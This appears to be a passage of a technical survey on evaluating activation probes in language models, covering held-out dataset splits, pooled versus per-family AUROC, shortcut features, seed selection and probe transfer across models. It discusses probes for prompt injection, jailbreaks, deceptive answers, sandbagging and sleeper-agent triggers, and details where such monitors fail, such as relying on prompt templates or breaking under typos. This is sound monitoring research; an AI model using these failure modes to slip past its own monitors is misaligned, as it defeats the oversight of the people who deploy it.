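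David and colleagues instead fixed the threshold at 0.5. They argue that tuning it on each held-out dataset would test the probe together with a calibration step that users may be unable to carry out on new text. The drawback showed on APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools, where all five types of probe flagged at least 97% of the conversations as malicious.

Nesting is easy to break in two-stage analyses. In one of Kirin's analyses, a second model combined the probe's score with other features. The scores for the second model's training rows came from probes trained on the test fold's labels. Kirin acknowledges that this procedure isn't fully nested.

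### Holding out each family in turn

The last step rotates through all the families because a single held-out family may happen to be easy or hard. Yu, Kong and colleagues did this with eight types of scenario, training on seven and testing on the eighth in each fold. When they tested a probe on laboratory stories, for example, its training data contained none. They also collected real stories from Reddit, which they split into ten random folds. Their main charts combine both sets of stories and both languages, so the accuracy of nearly 90% for intention and obligation in the larger models doesn't measure generalisation to new scenarios alone.

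The same folds are also a fair test of simpler methods. Yu, Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on short strings of characters from each story, without using the language model. The probes beat this classifier at most layers in three of the five models. This result makes it less likely that the probes rely only on wording that all the scenarios share.

That check matters because holding out families removes only the cues that differ between them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The test data come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attacks appear at predictable points and usually make the text longer. A logistic regression on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the length of the text had an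 AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications absent from its training data. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the standard test.

The study exposed the shared cue by comparing examples within each family. It paired every attack with a "clean twin" that lacked only the injected text. Against these twins, the AUROC of the seven-number baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes had a median of 0.90 in new applications, so they detected something of the injection itself, though less reliably than the standard test suggested.

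Goel and colleagues trained probes on four of five types of error, such as a wrong unit or an answer that is off by one, and tested them on the fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every combination of model and held-out type, which is good evidence that the probes don't just recognise the marks of particular errors. A held-out type contains no error-free examples, so the researchers took those from a common pool, but they don't make clear whether the probes had trained on the same text. If they had, the test is weaker evidence of how often the probes would raise false alarms on new problems.

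### Scoring the folds

Many families contain only one class, which leaves AUROC undefined because it compares positive with negative examples. Of David and colleagues' 29 datasets, nine contain only malicious prompts and 13 only harmless ones, so only seven have an AUROC. For the other 22, the researchers report the share of malicious prompts caught or the share of harmless prompts passed at a threshold of 0.5. Even a defined AUROC can rest on few examples of one class. AgentDojo, one of the seven, is 99% malicious, so only about 50 of its 5,000 prompts are harmless.

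There are two ways to combine the AUROCs that exist. One can calculate AUROC for each family and average the results, or pool all the examples and calculate it once. David and colleagues did both for five types of probe:

| Probe | Mean of the seven AUROCs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token of the user's message | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
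| MLP (a small neural network), all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention (learns which tokens to weight), all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| MultiMax (uses the highest-scoring tokens), all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 |

The attention probe ranks first by the mean across datasets, but a linear probe ranks first when the data are pooled. The rankings differ because pooling also compares malicious prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another. Suppose a probe scores two malicious prompts in family A at 0.9 and 0.8 and two harmless ones at 0.7 and 0.6. In family B, it scores the malicious prompts at 0.4 and 0.3 and the harmless ones at 0.2 and 0.1. The AUROC is 1 within each family. But in the pooled data, the malicious prompts from B score below the harmless ones from A, so only 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

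David and colleagues attribute the MLP's drop from 0.844 to 0.747 to scores that aren't comparable between datasets, even though the probe often ranks prompts well within a dataset. They say leave-one-family-out makes this worse because a separately trained probe scores each dataset, and nothing forces the probes to use the same scale.

Pooling can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose nine of ten prompts in family A are malicious and nine of ten in family B are harmless, and the probe gives every prompt in A a score of 0.8 and every prompt in B a score of 0.2. It can't tell malicious from harmless prompts within either family, so its AUROC is 0.5 in each, but the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

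Kirin had to rule out a similar effect when predicting whether Ouro would answer logic questions correctly, because a probe could get a high pooled AUROC just by detecting hard questions. Kirin therefore also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, treating each question as a small family. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, so question difficulty can't fully explain its performance.

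The mean better measures whether a probe can rank examples within a new family. A monitor that applies one threshold to all its traffic also needs comparable scores across families, which the pooled AUROC partly measures. To estimate this comparability for a single probe, a researcher can hold out several families at once and score them all with that probe.

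## What held-out families reveal

Fomin held out whole datasets to see how much of a probe's near-perfect score depends on familiar data. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Two of them, Mosscap and Gandalf, record attempts to extract the same password from the same system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Fomin merged these two into one family, leaving 17 families to hold out one at a time.

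AUROC fell in all four language models that Fomin tested, and the drop on Llama-3.1-8B was one of the smaller ones:

| Language model | AUROC with random folds | AUROC with datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the drops as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two scores for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9.

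The held-out scores could be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer for most of the models by its accuracy on the held-out datasets. They could also be too low, because each one pools the predictions of 17 probes whose scales may differ. But mismatched scales can't fully explain why held-out scores are lower. David and colleagues' linear probe averaged only 0.814 within held-out datasets, where differences of scale between datasets have no effect, compared with 0.998 on pooled data with random folds.

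The drop varied widely between datasets. Six of them have official test sets, so Fomin could compare probes that had trained on a dataset with probes that hadn't, though the two groups were tested on different samples of prompts. Accuracy on SafeGuard was 97.9% for probes that had trained on it and 96.7% for those that hadn't. On jayavibhav, the figures were 94.5% and 69.1%. Results also varied between language models. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The average over 17 datasets is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will do on a new dataset.

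### Recognising the dataset

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so recognising one of them is enough to label its prompts, and the activations make this easy. Fomin trained a logistic regression to identify the source dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the probes and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token.

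Single-class datasets don't account for the whole drop, since accuracy on five datasets with a reasonable mix of classes also fell by an average of 12.5 points. Fomin therefore looked for shortcuts more generally, meaning features that are useful only because a particular dataset is in the training data. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j(−i) its weight in a probe trained without dataset i. The feature's retention is

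r_j = the smallest value of w_j(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full probe, 0.76 without the Enron e-mails, 0.1 without jayavibhav, and about 0.8 without any one of the others. Its retention is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the probe relies on it mainly because of jayavibhav. A negative retention means the feature's weight changes sign, so the feature counts as evidence of an attack in one probe and of a harmless prompt in another.

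Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B are shortcuts, and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. Fomin found that the share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Low retention doesn't always mean that a feature is spurious. Training may have moved the weight to another feature that carries the same information. And if only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is held out.

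Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B changed pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could take their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

None of seven standard remedies closed the gap either. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes or the types of attack, and training the probe against a second classifier that predicts the dataset. Their effects on held-out performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of e-mail attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets seem to carry some of the information about attacks as well, which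 would explain why it is hard to remove the dataset information without losing information about attacks.

### Degrees of "held out"

Leaving out one dataset may not remove much if the training data still contain a similar one. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of direct requests for harmful help. Fomin's probes caught 71.1% of these requests when one dataset was absent from training, but only 44.6% when both were. For jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and for instructions hidden in other text, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by at most one point. It isn't obvious in advance whether leaving out a whole category will give a very different result from leaving out one dataset.

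In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* had already found that training a probe on one dataset helps it on related ones. The study fitted about 1,500 linear probes by combining eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. To score a probe on an unfamiliar dataset, it divided the probe's accuracy by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes scored above 80% on this measure.

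Recovering 80% of the best probe's accuracy is easier than it sounds. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is 95% accurate, guessing recovers 53% of that accuracy, and a probe needs to be only 76% accurate to recover 80%. The datasets also clustered by the three papers they came from, each of which had its own prompt style. Testing a probe on another dataset from the same paper may therefore have changed the topic but kept a similar format.

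Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, use a framework called ProbeDrift to test how probes perform at different distances from their training data. The probes predict how good a language model's answer is in question answering and summarisation. For each test dataset, they train a probe in five ways, each with 1,800 examples. The training data ranges from data similar to the test dataset to a single dataset from a different task.

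Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It comes from discarding the model's answers one by one, starting with those that the probe rates least reliable, and tracking the average quality of the answers that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

PRR = (A for the probe − A for random discarding) / (A for perfect discarding − A for random discarding)

For example, if the three areas are 0.75 for the probe, 0.60 for random discarding and 0.90 for perfect discarding, PRR is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5. An uninformative probe scores about 0, and one that always discards the worst remaining answer scores 1.

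The next table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on three question-answering datasets with short answers. SAPLMA is the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced. The baseline needs no training because it uses only the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer.

| Training data | SAPLMA, middle layer | SAPLMA, last layer | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
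| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and a different task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beats the baseline only when it is trained on the same dataset it is tested on. In the other four settings, the model's output probabilities work better than the probe. Most of these figures come from a single seed, though repeat runs showed the same overall decline.

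The middle-layer scores don't fall steadily from top to bottom. Training on one dataset from the same task gave 0.26, while training on several from a different task gave 0.35. Most of this reversal comes from CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset, where the scores were 0.03 and 0.33. On TriviaQA the scores were in the expected order, 0.46 and 0.36. A varied training set may sometimes help more than a closely related one, but Stacey and colleagues caution that their settings also differ in answer length and task difficulty. The five rows are therefore only a rough scale of distance.

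How far the scores fall also depends on how the answers are graded. The figures in the table use AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. With another language model as the judge, the middle-layer probe scored 0.68 on familiar data and 0.45 in the last setting, so it kept 66% of its score, compared with 51% under AlignScore. On datasets with long answers, graded by AlignScore, the probe scored only 0.32 on familiar data and at most 0.12 elsewhere. The baseline was uninformative on these datasets, with a score of −0.01.

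ProbeDrift also shows that a choice can look unimportant on familiar data and matter a great deal elsewhere. In a smaller experiment with two language models, Stacey and colleagues compared ways of reading the activations:

| Activations used | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
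| Last layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.52 | −0.05 |

A researcher who saw only the first column of scores would have little reason to prefer the average to the last token. This further supports choosing the layer and token position with whole families held out. More elaborate probes didn't help much. A five-layer network did slightly better than the standard SAPLMA on familiar data (0.60 against 0.58) and slightly worse on the new task (0.21 against 0.25).

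Some probes transfer well between similar datasets. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a language model's reasoning would lead to a correct answer, so that the model could abstain when it was likely to fail. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did almost as well on the much harder problems of OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when transferring from OlympiadBench to GSM8K, but the transferred probes still beat every baseline. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on the difficulty or style of one dataset. But both datasets are mathematics, so the results don't show whether the probe would work on, say, legal questions.

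### The type of deception

For a deception probe, the subject of the training examples may matter less than the type of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes that learn from pairs of system prompts, a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The language model processes a factual statement as though it were its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two conditions apart. The method withholds the activations for the last five tokens from the probe, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting whether the statement is true.

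Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. They then tested the probes on richer scenarios in which the model wrote its own replies. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the set of facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The sets of facts differed in subject and sentence structure but all consisted of factual statements, so a bigger change in content might have mattered more. Still, holding out one set of facts at a time would probably have made these probes look much more general than they are.

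The best prompt pair differed from one test set to another. The default pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, and the best single pair, chosen on separate validation data, gave 0.721. The researchers also wrote 23 pairs based on a taxonomy of deception that includes bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Using the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one question set where the model can answer correctly but has an incentive to lie, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

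The figure of 0.797 is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked the winning pair by its score on the test data. But the matching probe also often beat the default one in an experiment on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance. Lucky selection is therefore less likely to be the full explanation.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured transfer between three types of deception in four sizes of Gemma 3. In the first type, a system prompt tells the model to give false answers to factual questions. In the second, the model plays a deceptive character. The third comes from a benchmark called MASK and consists of answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 27 billion weights:

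| Training data | Tested on false answers | Tested on roleplay | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each probe is almost perfect on its own type of deception, and most are at or below chance on the others. Reversing the scores of the probe at 0.147 would give 0.853, but a user would need labelled examples of the new type to know to reverse them.

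The choice of layer doesn't explain these failures. When Kumar retrained each probe at the layer that works best for the new type, the average AUROC on the 27B model fell by another 0.028. Differences in labelling could partly explain them. In the first dataset, an answer counts as deceptive if the system prompt asked for a lie, even if the model then told the truth. In the third, it counts as deceptive if it contradicts the model's apparent belief. A probe that correctly learned the first dataset's label wouldn't necessarily predict the third's.

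Transfer was better in some smaller models, so results from one language model were again a poor guide to results from another. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the roleplay probe scored 0.874 on false answers and 0.854 on contradicted beliefs.

### Cues that every family shares

Holding out families doesn't remove a cue that they all share, and such a cue can be enough for a perfect score. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B to distinguish lies from honest answers about geography, science and history, using 12 facts from each subject. AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations of training on one subject and testing on another. But Nyoma prompted every lie with the same roleplay template, an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer with a short, direct question. As Nyoma warns, the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

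Adding more subjects wouldn't help, because each would come with the same template. The results by layer are also somewhat suspicious. AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, where a model probably has information about the wording of its prompt but perhaps not yet about whether it will lie.

A stricter test would hold out the template itself. Nyoma did something close to this with anchored probes, which can be applied to a different language model. The average AUROC was 0.933 when only the language model changed, and 0.821 when the way of prompting the lies changed as well. Some of the signal therefore seems to carry over to a new format, but it is less general than the perfect scores across subjects suggested.

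Kumar's tests of writing style raise the same problem. On the 27B model, probes trained on plain text fell to chance when the model wrote in other styles, such as slang or sarcasm. Kumar then added four styles to the training data, including pirate speech and poetry, and tested on four others, where the average AUROC was 0.983. The probes now generalised well to new styles, which shows that the earlier failure came from narrow training data rather than a lack of information in the activations.

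However, the probe may be detecting the instruction in the system prompt, which in every style told the model whether to be honest or deceptive. In the dataset of factual questions, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of cases when its prompt asked for a lie. The probe treated these cases just like successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 on the 27B model. Kumar notes that the data are consistent with the probe detecting either an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out or only the presence of a certain kind of prompt.

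A classifier that used words instead of activations scored below 0.5 on the larger models. This result is inconclusive because the classifier presumably didn't see the system prompt, from which it could have determined the label.

A researcher can test whether a probe relies on a suspected cue by deleting the cue from the test prompts and checking whether the score falls. Any deletion changes the activations somewhat, so the researcher should also delete a random passage of the same length from a second copy of the prompts. If the score falls sharply only when the cue is missing, the probe depends on it. This test works well for a stray tag or heading, but less well for an instruction to lie. Deleting the instruction also removes the model's reason for lying, so even a perfect deception probe would stop detecting deception.

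A family test also can't reveal weaknesses to changes that are missing from all the families, such as typing errors when every dataset is carefully typed, however varied the content. David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 small typing errors in each test prompt, mostly near the end, where their linear probe reads its activation. Even on familiar datasets, the share of malicious prompts that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, with false alarms held at 1%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The effect of a typo on the activations fades within about ten tokens, so they added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activation there. This reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

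### When the information is still there

If a probe fails on a new family, the activations there may contain no usable information about the property. The simplest check is to train a second probe on the new family. Natarajan and colleagues did this for their ten deception datasets, and the new probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still predict the quality of answers when trained and tested on the same dataset. In both studies, the information was available, but the original probes had learned the wrong way to read it.

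The second probe needs as much scrutiny as the first. Because it was trained on the new family, it may rely on shortcuts specific to that family. An AUROC of 0.993 shows that something in the activations separates the labels in that dataset, but it doesn't show that the probe is detecting deception.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether the original training data could have produced a better probe. They trained probes on roleplaying scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

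They then described each activation by its principal components, the directions in which the roleplaying activations vary most. From the first 100 components, they added one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved transfer to the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from roleplaying data. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset with about 15 components, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. The roleplaying data could therefore support a probe that transfers, but ordinary training put too much weight on components that don't.

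This search used labels from the new dataset, so it shows what is possible but does not provide a method for unfamiliar data. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the roleplaying examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked it which components would generalise. A probe using the 19 components it rated highest reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The idea looks promising, but the evidence comes from one language model and one training set.

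Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that poor transfer doesn't imply that a language model has several separate notions of truth, though researchers have sometimes taken it as evidence of this. The team trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. One contains sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

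In the other dataset, a prompt asks for the statements of a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as a lie. A probe for literal truth ought to do badly there, because the labels depend on what the user expects rather than on what is true. Failure on sycophantic lies is more informative, because in those cases the model gives an answer that it had rejected when nobody was pressing it.

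Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains, and it did well on every one. A single direction can therefore separate honest from dishonest answers across domains, even where probes trained on one domain fail to transfer to another. If a different direction fits one domain's training data just as well, a probe trained only on that domain may learn it instead.

They could also account for which probes transferred. For a probe with weights w_A from one domain and a probe with weights w_B from the test domain, they calculated

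similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine of the angle between the two directions. The formula is in fact the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since w_B is nearly perfect on its own domain, it makes sense that a probe whose scores closely track those of w_B also does well. But finding w_B takes labelled examples from the test domain, so the formula can explain a failure after the event and can't predict one on a family without labels.

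Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on every available domain and scored it by cross-validation on new examples from those same domains. Its success shows that those domains share a direction, but it doesn't show whether the probe would catch another kind of lie. Testing that requires a family that the researchers have kept out of the joint training.

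## Splitting by random seed

Random numbers enter a probing experiment at up to five points, and researchers may call any of them "the seed". They differ in what has to be rerun, what that costs and what a small spread of scores shows:

| Seed | What the researcher reruns | Cost of each new value | What a small spread shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split seed | The division into training and test data, then the probe | Usually seconds, with saved activations | The score doesn't depend much on which of these examples the probe trains on. |
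| Probe seed | The probe's training, on the same examples | Seconds to minutes | The training method reliably finds a probe of similar quality. |
| Sampling seed | The language model's own replies, their labels and their activations | Generating and labelling a new set of replies | The score isn't a fluke of one batch of replies. |
| Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning from the same base model, and everything after it | One fine-tuning run | The result recurs when developers apply this recipe to this base model. |
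| Pretraining seed | The whole of the language model's training | One pretraining run | The result belongs to the training recipe rather than to one model. |

The fine-tuning seed and the pretraining seed are both model seeds. An experiment has a sampling seed only if the language model generates some of the text, such as its own answers to questions. A new sampling seed can change the labels as well as the wording, because the model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

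Many scripts generate all their random numbers from a single seed. If the scores vary when that seed changes, nobody can tell whether the probe is sensitive to its starting weights or to its training examples. It is better to give each step its own seed and change one seed at a time.

### Why logistic regression has no probe seed

Training a logistic regression with a standard penalty means finding the weights w and bias b that minimise

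L(w, b) = Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only one list of weights minimises L. If two different lists did, then at the point halfway between them the first term would be at most the average of its two values, and the penalty would be strictly lower than the average of the two penalties. L would then be lower there than its minimum, which is impossible.

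A solver that runs until it converges will find the same weights wherever it starts. The default solver in scikit-learn also always starts from zero and uses no random numbers. Refitting such a probe on the same examples with a new seed therefore gives the same probe, and the spread across seeds is zero. If a report gives "±0.01 over five seeds" for a probe like this on a fixed language model, that variation must come from the split or from newly sampled text.

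Even as a measure of the split's effect, the spread tends to be too small, because the training sets overlap. Two random training sets that each contain 80% of the data share, on average, 80% of their examples. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used logistic regression to recognise unsafe requests and calculated margins of error by holding out each of eight groups of prompts in turn. Tsatsos warns that these margins are too narrow, because any two of the training sets share six of their seven groups.

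The probe seed matters again if the solver stops early, or if the probe has a hidden layer and so has many possible solutions. Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B with 1,000 steps of gradient descent from random starting weights. Every step used the whole training set, so the order of the examples couldn't matter. The best of 100 seeds had an AUROC 0.014 above the median seed, the largest gain of any design they compared. The median AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. The team attributes the low score to training settings it had tuned for much larger probes, so the variation between seeds probably reflects incomplete training.

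A probe's accuracy can be imprecise even if it is the same for every seed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, gives probe accuracies for three training seeds in seven models. For Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, the accuracy was 0.625 all three times. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests that there were only 48 test examples. With a test set that small, the 0.625 would have a standard error of about 0.07 from the sampling of examples alone.

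The same table shows the risk of relying on one seed. With seed 1729, which the study uses for its main results, the probe's accuracy was 0.938 on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and 0.833 on the instruction-tuned version. With seed 3141, it was 0.896 on both.

### The best of many seeds

When scores vary between seeds, the best score overstates how well a typical seed does. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 seeds is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5σ above it. A probe design with a mean AUROC of 0.90 and a σ of 0.01 would have a best score of about 0.925 across 100 seeds, on average. Another design with the same mean but only one seed would look worse just because it was run with fewer seeds.

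Choosing the seed on validation data avoids reusing the test data, but seeds that do well on one dataset may do only slightly better than average on another. If r is the correlation between validation and test scores across seeds, the seed with the best validation score out of 100 will on average score only r × 2.5σ above the mean on the test data. With r = 0.2 in the same example, that gain is 0.005 instead of 0.025.

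Kramár and colleagues measured this for their probes for cyberattack requests, using 100 seeds for each design. The table gives the weighted error rate on test data, where lower is better:

| Probe design | Seed with median validation loss | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
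| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Attention within short windows (the team's choice) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Choosing the attention probe's seed by its test score would have more than halved the reported error, from 0.038 to 0.018, without improving the probe's design. Choosing it by validation score reduced the error by only 0.003, and doing the same for one of the linear probes slightly increased its test error. This may be because the validation data was of a different kind from the test data. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed's performance closer to that of the best seed.

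They also compared designs in a way that accounts for seed selection. They drew seeds at random from each design's 100, picked the one with the lowest validation loss, and recorded its test loss. They repeated this many times to see how often one design beats another when both have the same chance of a lucky seed. Their chosen design beat both linear probes every time, but it won only 51% of the time against a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the ones that score well. The comparison doesn't account for chance differences due to the choice of test prompts.

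A search over probe designs can accidentally select lucky seeds. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came from seeds that suited their scoring rule. They reduced the problem by scoring each design with several seeds. To show typical performance, a researcher should report the median score over all the seeds and the spread around it. For a probe that a company will deploy, the right figure is the chosen seed's score on fresh data, as long as the researcher also reports how many seeds they tried.

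### Frozen probes on another training run

Applying a frozen probe to a model from another training run makes sense only if the two models arrange their activations in roughly the same way, and independently pretrained models generally don't.

A probe trained on one model may fail on another trained from a different seed, because the two models can order their activations differently. If a model's activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, shuffling the order of those numbers, and shuffling the weights that read and write them to match, leaves the model's output the same for every input. A frozen probe, however, would now multiply its weights by the wrong numbers. Pretraining starts from random weights, and nothing in the data favours one order over another, so two runs are unlikely to end up with the same order. Real models also differ by more than a shuffle, since a property that lies along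 one axis in the first model may be spread over many axes in the second.

Fine-tuning runs from one base model start with the same weights, so their internal representations are identical at first and diverge only during training. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed would probably diverge less than these successors, which differ in their whole training recipe, so it is reasonable to try a frozen probe on both runs.

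Tsatsos also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in their input. A direction that detected the trigger in one sleeper agent worked well in others with different hidden goals, but only if they came from the same base model.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separate pretraining runs using steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In Pythia models trained from different seeds, a vector from one model had the opposite of its intended effect in another. The paper predicts the same for any two large models trained independently, but according to its title, the largest model in its experiments was Pythia-70m, a very small model.

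Frozen probes might not reverse so consistently. On an unrelated model, a frozen probe should behave much like a random direction, and some of Yen's random directions had AUROCs far above or below 0.5. A frozen probe that scores 0.85 on a second pretraining run may therefore do so by chance. Comparing it with random directions on the same data would show whether 0.85 is unusual.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

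Instead of refitting the probe, a researcher can learn a map between the two models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out the algebra. Run the same neutral text through models A and B, and fit a matrix M and a vector m so that

h_A ≈ M h_B + m

Substituting this into the score of a probe trained on model A gives

w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·m + b)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is a linear probe for model B with weights Mᵀw.

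For example, suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and model A represents true statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0). The probe w = (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If model B uses (0, 1) and (0, −1) instead, the frozen probe gives both a score of 0, and its AUROC is 0.5. The matrix M that turns B's activations into A's swaps the two numbers, so Mᵀw is (0, 1), which separates B's statements perfectly.

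Fitting the map M uses no labels for the property the probe detects, so M can't relearn that property from labelled examples. The mapped probe will work only if both models represent the property along directions that M connects.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this on two Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million weights. They used 180,000 samples of web text to learn maps in both directions between the models' activations, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They then trained probes on the smaller model and applied them to the larger model's activations, mapped into the smaller model's activation space. Across eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were on average about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

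The maps lose some information. When the smaller model completed a computation from the larger model's mapped activations, its error in predicting the next token was 17% higher than when it ran on its own. Chen and colleagues also transferred probes that use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. These worked reasonably well on most datasets but badly on those about programming code and language. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features restored their accuracy, so the features still contained the information but the original probe weights no longer suited them.

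These two models differ in size and were trained on the same data, so the experiment doesn't directly test a change of seed. Two seeds of one size would probably be easier to map, since their activations have the same number of dimensions. If a mapped probe fails, either the map is poor or the second model represents the property differently. Refitting a probe on the second model shows whether a probe can read the property from that model's activations.

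### Refitting the probe on ten pretraining runs

Van der Wal and colleagues refitted their probes on every run in PolyPythias, their suite of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Few researchers can repeat this kind of test, because each run trains for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens.

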